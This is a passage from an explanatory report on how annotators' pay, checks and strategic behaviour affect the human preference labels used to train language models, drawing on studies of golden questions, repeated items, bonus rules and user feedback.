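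Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that standard models of noisy choice always produce data that meet the condition. If the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal preferences between options that nobody compared. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, response times can predict how often people would choose each option.

All of this concerns what people prefer given their incentives. If a bonus makes B attractive enough, annotators will pick B quickly, and the method will correctly show that they prefer B with the bonus. Pay can also stop speed from indicating how strong a preference is. If, as with the tax question, people who skim to save time pick B and people who read pick A, the quick choices of B will look like strong preferences.

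Response times are more useful for finding out how an incentive works. If annotators take two minutes per item on hourly pay and twenty seconds when paid per item, they have almost certainly changed how they read. A developer who saw only that their choices had changed might conclude that their preferences had changed.

### Paying people to name every option they like

Small payments can also measure how much a preference is worth. *Identifying Choice Correspondences* (Bouacida, 2021) used them to detect indifference, which is hidden when people can choose only one option. Participants in Paris chose among four short tasks: adding numbers, correcting spelling, remembering letters and copying letters. They saw all eleven menus of two or more tasks and could select as many tasks as they liked from each. At the end, the computer drew one menu and one of the tasks they had selected from it, and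 they did that task for three minutes for money.

Participants went through the menus several times. In one round, selecting extra tasks earned nothing. In another, selecting a whole menu earned one cent, and selecting part of it earned a proportional fraction of a cent. Without the bonus, someone who likes adding and copying equally may select either or both. With the bonus, she gains by selecting both. She should still leave out spelling, unless she dislikes it so little that a fraction of a cent makes up for the risk of having to do it.

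If people behave this way, the tasks they select without a bonus are all among their favourites, and the tasks they select with a bonus include all their favourites. When the two selections match, the analyst knows the favourites exactly. Otherwise the selections are a lower and an upper limit. The results for 180 participants were:

| Result across all eleven menus | Participants |
|---|---|
| The two selections always matched, so full recovery | 33 (18%) |
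| The bonus only ever added tasks, so partial recovery | 72 (40%) |
| The bonus removed a task from at least one menu, so no recovery | 75 (42%) |

Most people in the last group broke the pattern on only one or two menus, perhaps by mistake. Of the 33 people with full recovery, 97% made choices that fitted a consistent ranking, compared with 57% of a separate group who had to pick one task each time. But people who give the same answers twice are probably already more consistent than average, and Bouacida considers the higher figure too optimistic.

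Even a one-cent bonus seems to have changed some answers. People with consistent rankings averaged 1.65 ties between tasks, out of six possible, without the bonus and 2.89 with it. Some of the extra ties may be real ones that people had not bothered to report, but others may be weak preferences that the bonus outweighed. This error is at least limited, because any preference recorded as a tie for this reason is worth less than the bonus.

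The method would be hard to use for AI answers. Participants who selected a task they disliked might have had to do it, but an annotator who approves a bad answer faces no such consequence. She could collect the bonus by approving everything. Even in the experiment, nine participants selected every task every time, and Bouacida left them out of the 180.

### Asking what a better answer is worth

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proposes using money to measure how much better one AI answer is than another. Comparisons don't record how strong a preference is, so they can't show whether improving an answer to a medical question matters more than improving one about style. Two people who disagree about that could make identical comparisons while wanting different models, so no training method that uses only comparisons can satisfy both.

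The proposal is to ask labelers for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If that amount is w, training adjusts the scores r to make this penalty small:

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)².

A $5 improvement then counts five times as much as a $1 improvement. With enough data, the method finds the best available model, as long as the stated amounts are accurate and each extra dollar has the same utility.

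Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five labelers, who reported that each took 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. In one test, labelers also said which of two models they preferred overall, where the two differed on only three questions. Training on the amounts favoured the model the labelers preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for a standard method that used only the comparisons.

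The gains were smaller when a full language model was trained on the data. The model favoured the preferred answer in 51.6% of new pairs, against 51.1% with the standard method. Weighting pairs by the stated amounts raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. One would expect this if the method concentrates on important differences, and it did worse than the standard method on differences of style.

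The payments were hypothetical, however. Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that real and hypothetical amounts usually don't differ much. They also rescale each labeler's amounts, which would remove a uniform overstatement. But if overstatement grows with value, as Schmidt and Bijmolt found for products, the method would give too much weight to the improvements labelers valued most.

Stated amounts don't remove the problem of unknown incentives either. The labelers earned about $15 an hour plus bonuses for agreeing with each other, so they had some reason to name the figure they expected others to name. An analyst would need to know about that bonus to interpret the amounts, just as she would to interpret ordinary comparisons.

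### Watching people decide when they might be wrong

People also reveal how much things matter to them when they risk a mistake. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, use the example of a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one. Treating a healthy patient has a cost of c, and failing to treat a sick one has a cost of 1 − c. The expected costs are

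treat: (1 − q) × c

don't treat: q × (1 − c).

Treatment has the lower expected loss when q is greater than c. If a doctor treats every patient whose q is above 0.2 and nobody below, c is 0.2, and she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

Now suppose a perfect test tells the doctor who is having a heart attack. She treats exactly those patients, but so would a doctor who considered a missed heart attack a hundred times as bad, or only half as bad. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can identify c from any number of such decisions. Decisions reveal the trade-off only in uncertain cases, and mostly in those near the doctor's threshold.

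They also calculate how many decisions are enough. To estimate c to within ε with a probability of error of at most δ, an analyst needs about

ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions give c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738.

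The method can allow for some kinds of error. If a hurried doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the analyst can use the probabilities that those two measurements imply. The analyst may still be able to identify c without knowing which information the doctor ignores, but that requires further assumptions and much more data. Every version works only if the analyst knows how likely each patient was to be ill and the doctor minimises expected cost, which people don't always do.

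Many labelling tasks involve the same kind of decision, such as whether to flag an answer as harmful. Suppose an annotator considers a missed harmful answer four times as bad as a false alarm, so she flags any answer with a probability of harm above 20%. If the platform introduces a fine for false alarms that is as bad for her as the false alarm itself, a miss becomes only twice as bad as a false alarm, and her threshold rises to 33%. An analyst who didn't know about the fine would conclude that she cared less about harm than she does.

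A record of the fine would make the shift from 20% to 33% useful evidence. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating separate thresholds for patients with and without insurance, to check whether a doctor applies the same standard to both. A developer could do the same for annotators paid in different ways. If she assigned the fine at random, the shift would measure its effect.

### Writing the payment down

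All these methods are easier to use if somebody records what people earned and why. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 papers, published up to November 2023, on experiments in which online workers made decisions with AI help. The review doesn't cover datasets for training language models, but many of the workers come from the same kinds of platform as those used for such datasets.

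| What the researchers reported | Papers out of 97 |
|---|---|
| Base pay | 83 |
| A bonus | 52 |
| A possible effect of incentives on the results | 12 |
| How they explained the pay to participants | 5 |
| Nothing about incentives | 8 |

Most papers include some information about pay, but often too little to reconstruct what a participant stood to gain. Readers can't judge how much a flat payment of $2.50 tempted participants to hurry unless the paper also gives the time the work took. If there was a bonus, they need the exact rule, because the words "performance bonus" aren't enough to calculate what careful work was worth. In one of the experiments, participants gained 5 cents for a correct prediction and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. On a question with two possible answers, someone who guesses earns 1.5 cents on average under that rule, and someone who is right 80% of the time earns 3.6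 cents, so careful work is worth an extra 2.1 cents a question.

The pay participants expect can also differ from the pay they receive. Kaur and colleagues describe a study in which researchers promised a $2 bonus to at least the most thorough half of participants, then gave it to everyone. Payroll records would show a flat payment, even though participants had worked believing they were competing for the bonus.

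Kaur and colleagues offer a template for reporting the purpose of the incentives, the hourly rate, the average and median earnings, the largest possible bonus and the rule that turns performance into money. That is enough to describe an experiment in which everyone works on the same terms. In a preference dataset, the terms can change from one comparison to the next, so each choice needs its own record:

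| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| A code for the annotator | Keeps one person's choices together without giving her name |
| Base pay and its unit (hour, item or batch) | Shows what an extra minute of reading cost her |
| Bonuses and penalties, with the exact rule | Shows which answer paid more, and how much care was worth |
| The wording of the pay instructions | Shows what she believed she would earn |
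| How she came to be on this pay (at random, by topic or by her own choice) | Shows whether a comparison between payment structures is fair |
| The chance of a check, and what follows from failing it | Shows what a careless answer risked |
| The answers on offer, their positions, and whether she could answer "no preference" | Separates her taste from the effects of the form |
| Start and finish times | Shows haste, and dates any change in pay |
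| Whether she had judged the same pair before | Allows the analyst to measure how often she disagrees with herself |

Payroll systems and labelling software already hold much of this data, and a developer can store the pay rules once per batch and link each choice to them. The hardest field to fill in later is how each annotator came to work under their pay rules, because payroll records may show who earned what but rarely show whether the platform assigned the work or the annotator picked it from a list.

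## How does annotators' pay affect the labels that train language models?

Annotators work under different arrangements. Cai and Li (2025) write in *Users as Annotators* that major developers employ teams of full-time annotators. Data companies such as Scale AI, Appen and Outlier also supply labels, and researchers recruit people on platforms such as Prolific, where members do short tasks for a fee. Someone paid per task has a reason to hurry that someone on a salary may not have.

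Checks on annotators' work also vary. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe the current system as relying on an honour code or on cumbersome checks by experts. They quote a Reddit user, who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, as saying that some workers tried to cheat and then complained about losing their accounts and pay. One anonymous post is weak evidence, but the penalty it describes is severe. An annotator who could lose her pay for finished work has a strong reason to avoid looking careless, which isn't quite the same as a reason to be careful. The paper's general description of the system doesn't include her rate of pay, how many of her answers somebody checks, or what the checker counts as a mistake.

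### Attention as a share of items

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, which shares four authors with the paper on golden questions, start from a simple model of carelessness. An annotator attends to a share η (the Greek letter eta) of the items and clicks at random on the rest. When she attends, she picks answer A with probability p, the share of the whole population that prefers A:

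P(she picks A) = η × p + (1 − η) × 0.5.

This is the blind-clicking formula from the first section, with η in place of 1 − q. It has the same form as the correction for guessing in the online gambles.

The developer wants to know η, but can't prove an annotator wrong on any single item, because careful people also disagree. The developer can't infer η from the quality of the finished language model either, because developers train on labels from many annotators, often mixed with labels from AI systems.

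The model makes two strong assumptions. The first is that an annotator's η is the same on easy and hard items, although the online gamblers seem to have guessed less when one option was obviously better. The second is that every careless answer is a coin flip. A hurried annotator who always picks the shorter answer violates this assumption and causes more trouble than one who guesses at random.

### Checking against an expert

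The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same items and count how often the two agree. Let r be the annotator's probability of picking A and pₑ the expert's. If they answer independently, they agree when both pick A or both pick B:

P(agree) = r × pₑ + (1 − r) × (1 − pₑ).

Under the attention model, r − 0.5 equals η × (p − 0.5), so this simplifies to

P(agree) = 0.5 + 2η × (p − 0.5) × (pₑ − 0.5).

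The effect of attention on agreement depends only on the product of two distances, which are how far each person's probability of preferring A is from 0.5. On a close comparison both distances are small, so their product is tiny. If each person prefers A with probability 0.6, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and full attention raises agreement from 50% to only 52%.

| Probability that each prefers A | Agreement at full attention | Agreement at 80% attention | Checks needed to tell them apart |
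|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 52.0% | 51.6% | About 170,000 |
| 0.8 | 68.0% | 64.4% | About 1,900 |
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 82.4% | About 190 |

The last column is a rough calculation that allows a 5% chance of accusing a careful annotator and a 5% chance of missing a careless one.

A cleverer test would use the labels themselves instead of just counting agreements. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how good any such test can be, even if the tester knows the true preference probability for every item. With n checked items, the two chances of error must add up to at least

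½ × e^(−n × D),

where D measures how different the labels of careful and careless annotators look. For pairs with a probability of 0.6, D is only about 0.0008, so no test could bring the total chance of error down to 10% with fewer than about 1,900 items.

Real datasets mix close pairs with clear ones, which makes checking easier. Liu and colleagues used reward models to estimate the preference probabilities and calculated that reducing the errors to a reasonable level would take between 100 and 500 checked items on three datasets, PKU, Helpsteer and Ultra. A fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its comparisons are clear. These figures are optimistic because a real expert doesn't know the true probabilities. If an annotator labels 1,000 items a week, a weekly check would still require an expert to repeat a few hundred of them. A company that could afford this could hire the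 experts to do the labelling instead, but it would then need a way to check them too.

The rate of agreement between the annotator and the expert is also not enough to identify η, the share of items the annotator attends to. Averaged over many items, this rate is (1 + c × η) / 2, where c is the average of 4 × (p − 0.5) × (pₑ − 0.5) and measures how far the expert's tastes match the annotator's. The data therefore determine only the product of c and η. If the two agree on 70% of items, the product is 0.4. The annotator could be attending to 80% of items and partly sharing the expert's tastes (c = 0.5), or attending to half of the items and sharing more of the expert's tastes (c = 0.8).

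In the worst case, c is negative. Suppose the expert prefers A with probability 0.95 and careful annotators prefer B with probability 0.95. An annotator at full attention agrees with the expert 9.5% of the time, and one at 80% attention agrees 17.6% of the time, so the careless annotator looks better. Liu and colleagues think it unlikely that an expert and an annotator would disagree on most items, and that seems right. But they may well disagree on some kinds of item, such as those where the choice depends on how much technical detail an answer needs. An annotator with a bonus at stake would then benefit from learning what the expert prefers and entering that instead of their own preference.

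### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the annotator with herself. The developer slips some items into her work a second time and counts how often her two answers match. If she isn't attending, they match half the time. If she is, they match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ is the chance that her second answer is no better than a guess. Weighting these by how often she attends gives

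P(her answers match) = 0.5 + η × (1 − δ) / 2.

The preference probability p no longer appears, so close comparisons no longer make carelessness harder to detect, and we don't have to assume that she shares anyone else's tastes. With δ at 0.02, her answers match 99% of the time at full attention and 89% at 80% attention. About 60 repeated items are enough to distinguish these two levels of attention with the same 5% chances of error as before, and no expert has to review them.

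This advantage depends on careful annotators repeating their own answers, but they may waver, as the earlier 73% example showed. If a careful annotator picks A with probability 0.6 each time she is asked, her answers match only 52% of the time. The expert check has the same rate, so the advantage disappears. Liu and colleagues' condition covers this case, since repeated questions are more informative only when 1 − δ is larger than c. They expect δ to be small for a committed annotator, but it is less obvious that δ is small when she compares two similar answers to a vague question.

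The more serious weakness is the assumption that careless answers match half the time. Solving the formula for attention gives

η = (2 × share of matches − 1) / (1 − δ).

An annotator who always picks the shorter answer without reading either one will make the same choice whenever a comparison is repeated. With δ at 0.02, the formula puts her attention at 102%, slightly above that of someone who reads every word. Swapping the positions of the answers would detect a person who always clicks on the left, but not one who goes by length or a confident tone. For example, the annotator with the tax question would have picked the confident wrong answer both times.

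If annotators learn that the developer pays for consistency, the check could even encourage them to adopt a rule like this. Such a rule can reverse the ranking of two answers, which random clicks can't do.

### Questions with known answers

A third check is to mix in "golden questions", test questions whose answers the developer already knows. An annotator who follows a fixed rule about length will fail some of these, as long as the right answer is sometimes the longer one. In their paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues argue that the answers must be clear, because even a careful annotator can get a close comparison wrong, and that the questions must look like the others, because otherwise annotators will concentrate on the test questions and skim the rest.

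To find such test questions cheaply, Liu and colleagues use a reward model to predict people's choices and keep the pairs with the most confident predictions. On most of the six datasets they tried, more than 90% of the most confident tenth of predictions matched the recorded preferences. Experts can then review the selected pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few dozen and about a hundred test questions, because annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

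An experiment on Prolific tested the idea with 90 annotators, who each chose the safer of two answers for nine prompts. Two of the nine were test questions. Half the annotators saw two ordinary-looking test questions that a reward model had picked. The other half saw the same questions with an added instruction to choose a particular response, a common attention check in surveys. All annotators could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both test questions right.

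| Type of test question | Accuracy on the other seven, passed the test | Accuracy on the other seven, failed the test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated better annotators from worse ones more clearly, but with only 45 people in each group, that advantage could easily be luck. The bonus was the same for both groups, so the experiment compares types of test rather than types of pay.

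Choosing test questions with a reward model can also lead the developer to pay new annotators for repeating old mistakes. For example, if earlier annotators were in a hurry and their labels trained the model to favor short answers, it may be most certain about pairs in which the shorter answer won. The main protection is the review of the shortlist by human experts, who would have to notice that the answers treated as correct were suspiciously short.

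### A threshold bonus or pay in proportion

Once the developer can measure an annotator's attention, even roughly, it has to decide how to pay for it. Economists study such decisions with a principal–agent model, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) whose effort it can't see. Here, the developer is the principal and the annotator is the agent. The annotator values money but dislikes both effort and uncertain pay. The developer first chooses the payment rule, and the annotator then chooses how much attention to give.

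Liu and colleagues compare two simple rules. A threshold bonus pays a fixed sum if she passes at least a certain number of checks, and linear pay rises with the share she passes. Suppose a developer repeats 100 items and a careful annotator always matches her earlier answer (δ = 0). It could pay $10 for 90 or more matches, or 10 cents per match. In this invented example, her expected earnings are:

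| Share of items she attends to | Expected matches | Chance of the bonus | Expected bonus | Expected linear pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85 | 10% | $0.99 | $8.50 |
| 80% | 90 | 58% | $5.83 | $9.00 |
| 90% | 95 | 99% | $9.89 | $9.50 |
| 100% | 100 | 100% | $10.00 | $10.00 |

The bonus gives the annotator a strong reason to raise her attention from 70% to 90%, but almost none to go further. With linear pay, each extra ten percentage points of attention earns her 50 cents. The developer could raise that amount by lowering her base pay and paying more per match.

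Adding checks helps the threshold bonus less than it would if the annotator's attention were fixed. If her attention stayed fixed above the required level, her chance of failing by bad luck would fall exponentially as the number of checks grew. But an annotator who knows that the test has become more accurate can safely reduce her attention until it is only just above that level. Some risk of failing therefore remains, and because she dislikes risk, the developer has to pay her more to accept it.

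Liu and colleagues measure the cost of each rule as the gap between what the developer gains under it and what it would gain if it could observe attention directly. For n checks, the gap shrinks in proportion to

1 / √(I × n × log n) for a threshold bonus, and

1 / (I × n) for linear pay.

With n checks, the gap is Θ(1/√(I n log n)) with a bonus and Θ(1/(I n)) with linear pay, where I, the Fisher information, measures how much one check reveals about attention. The Θ means that these results hold up to a constant factor when n is large. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the gap by three quarters with linear pay and by a little over half with a bonus. No payment rule can shrink the gap at a faster rate than linear pay.

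These results compare rates, so a bonus could still be better when there are few checks. A bonus also gives the developer clearer control, as the golden-questions paper points out, because a well-designed threshold keeps attention above a chosen level. An earlier result by Frick and colleagues also favours bonuses. It shows that the gap for a bonus shrinks exponentially when the agent can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort. Liu and colleagues consider a continuous choice of effort more realistic for annotators.

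The quality of the check matters as much as the payment rule. For both the expert check and repeated questions,

I = c² / (1 − c²η²),

with 1 − δ in place of c for repeated questions. At 80% attention, I is about 2.5 for repeated questions with δ at 0.02 and about 0.0016 for an expert check on pairs with a probability of 0.6. With linear pay, the expert check would need more than 1,500 times as many items to achieve the same gap.

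An annotator who didn't mind risk would care only about her average pay, so a single check with a large enough reward would make her as attentive as the developer wanted. On those close pairs, however, the reward per match would have to be about 25 times as large as with repeated questions, and her pay would depend mostly on luck, which few people would accept.

All of these results assume that an annotator who passes a check was attentive. If an annotator can pass by always choosing the shorter answer, linear pay rewards her for doing that as reliably as it rewards attention.

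### Annotators who want to steer the model

So far, this section has considered annotators who care about money and effort. Annotators may also misreport their preferences to influence the finished model, as the first section mentioned. Siththaranjan and colleagues connect this motive to voting theory, because standard fitting ranks answers by how often they win. Voters can manipulate such a rule by ranking a strong rival of their favorite lower than they honestly would.

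In an invented example, five annotators each compare all three pairs of answers A, B and C. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, A, C. Everyone agrees that C is the worst. If all five are honest, A wins 80% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so the reward model puts A first. Now suppose the two who prefer B claim to like C better than A:

| | Share of comparisons won, honest | Share won when two annotators misreport |
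|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 0% | 20% |

B now comes first, although most annotators prefer A. A test question comparing A with C would expose the two who lied, because all the annotators' true preferences agree on that pair. Repeating questions wouldn't expose them, since they can tell the same lie twice.

Annotators who will never use the model have little reason to skew their labels to influence it, but employees of a company that the model might recommend, or supporters of a political cause, have more reason to do so.

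One remedy is to combine reports so that annotators gain nothing by exaggerating. Suppose three annotators want answers of 100, 200 and 600 words, and the developer aims for the average, 300. The third can raise it to 500 by claiming to want 1,200. If the developer uses the median instead, the target is 200 words whether she says 600 or 1,200, and no one else can gain by lying either. But the median gives a worse result when everyone is honest, leaving these annotators 21% more dissatisfied in total than the average would if dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their ideal length. The method also requires preferences that fall along a single scale, and preferences about whole answers rarely do.

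A developer can also accept partial protection against misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines a training method as ε-strategyproof if no labeler can gain more than a small amount ε by misreporting. It measures the welfare lost under a method by the ratio of the labelers' average welfare under the trained model to the highest average that any model could give them. The developer could also charge labelers, as described in the first section, but annotators who expect to be paid may object. Liu and colleagues describe a different approach, proposed by Hao and Duan in 2024, in which the developer works with the same annotators repeatedly and gradually learns which of them is the most accurate. Until it does, it remains exposed to misreporting by the others.

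People can also misreport to change which questions they get, if software uses their earlier answers to choose the next one. Choosing questions this way saves time by skipping those that would reveal little. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, study the problem in economics experiments. In their main example, an experimenter offers Bob either a sure amount or a coin flip for $1. She raises the sure amount until he accepts it, then picks one of the questions she asked and pays him according to his answer. Bob soon realises that if he keeps choosing the coin flip, she will offer him more.

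To put invented numbers on this, suppose that when Bob stops at x dollars, the chance that she pays him for that last question is 1 − x. Otherwise he gets the coin flip, worth 50 cents on average. If he doesn't mind risk, his expected payoff is

x × (1 − x) + 0.5 × x.

If he stops at his true value of 50 cents, he earns 50 cents on average, but he earns the most, 56 cents on average, by stopping at 75 cents. An experimenter who took 75 cents as his true value would conclude that he enjoys gambling. In Echenique and Prasad's model, where the utility of x dollars is x^σ and someone indifferent to risk has a σ of 1, she would estimate his σ at 2.4.

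Echenique and Prasad offer two solutions. The experimenter can leave the procedure alone and correct for Bob's strategy, because people who value the gamble more always stop later. This works only if she has the right model of how he reasons. Or she can base the payment only on his final decision and design it so that honesty is his best policy. She can then keep halving the range of possible values, which would find his value to the nearest cent in about seven questions. To keep people honest about more complicated preferences, their most general method may need a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of quantities to learn. For beliefs about uncertain events, they found a method nearly as fast as those that ignore incentives.

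An annotator could answer strategically in the same way if labelling software chose her next pair based on her earlier answers. If she were paid a fixed amount per item and noticed that her answers about medicine led to more long medical questions, she would have a reason to change those answers.

### What happens when the work or the pay changes

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested both kinds of change in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people on Prolific. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had planted the errors. Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect, and the others only had to click to mark it.

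People who had to enter a correction marked fewer figures as incorrect, accepting more wrong figures but rejecting fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

This real case resembles the invented form that requires a written reason for picking the longer answer, because in both, one option takes extra work. If the extra work had simply made people careless, they would probably have made more mistakes of both kinds. Instead, one kind became more common and the other less common, as a model with a payment term would predict. A developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed that the labels now leaned towards accepting the AI system's output.

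The experiment also varied pay. Everyone received £1.95, and half could earn another £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. This bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on the number of corrections. But the incentive was small, since someone with an average chance of winning could expect only an extra 7.5 pence, less than 4% of the basic fee. People who doubted they could reach the top 10% had even less reason to try.

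Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants were already doing their best on a difficult task. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those they needed to understand the rules for reporting emissions to spot. They wouldn't have learned the rules for more money, just as the students in Nairobi didn't learn to solve unfamiliar problems for a month's income. Attitudes to AI mattered more than the bonus did, and participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

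In the earlier research that Beck and colleagues review, some studies found that performance pay made online workers more engaged, others found no effect, and higher fixed pay didn't consistently produce better labels.

None of this evidence directly measures how pay affects preference labels. When annotators check a figure in a table, there is a right answer, so a bonus for accuracy can't tempt them to misreport a preference. The golden-questions experiment used preference data but offered everyone the same pay. A direct test would randomise the payment rule among people comparing the same pairs of AI answers, and measure both which answers they chose and how often they agreed with an expert.

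### Labels from people nobody pays

Developers can also get preference labels from their own users. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses to her question and asks which she prefers. Cai and Li see an important advantage in this, because a user knows what she meant to ask and often knows more about the subject than an annotator would. But she has no reason to choose carefully. Although she isn't paid, she still has an incentive to save time, and may click on either response to get on with her work instead of reading two long answers.

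The usual checks don't work here. The platform doesn't control what users ask, so it can't insert test questions, and it can't expect them to answer the same question twice. Cai and Li suggest generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. If μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model should win, a user with attention η picks it with probability

0.5 + η × (μ − 0.5).

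When μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and a user who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. An algorithm estimates how attention varies across all users, then estimates each user's attentiveness from their record. The developer trains only on labels from the attentive users. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the training of language models.

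The formula can't be used to measure a user's attentiveness unless μ is known. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or attend to only a fifth of the comparisons if μ is 1. Cai and Li either assume a plausible upper limit for μ or estimate it by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons. But with 50 labels and a true value of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.74, so the experts' labels might not even establish which model is stronger.

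Judging one person also takes many comparisons. Telling a fully attentive user from a random clicker takes about 60 if μ is 0.7 and about 265 if it is 0.6, again with a 5% chance of each error. Someone who sees a comparison only occasionally may never provide that many.

The main version of the method assumes that μ is the same for everyone, so it can mistake a user with unusual tastes for one who clicks at random. Suppose the stronger model writes longer answers and most users like them, but one user reads every response closely and prefers the shorter one about half the time. Her record looks exactly like that of someone who clicks at random, so the developer discards her labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their questions into account when μ varies. That helps if people who ask similar questions have similar tastes. If she asks the same questions as everyone else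 and differs only in taste, the filter will still remove her labels, and the remaining data will overstate how common the preference for long answers is.
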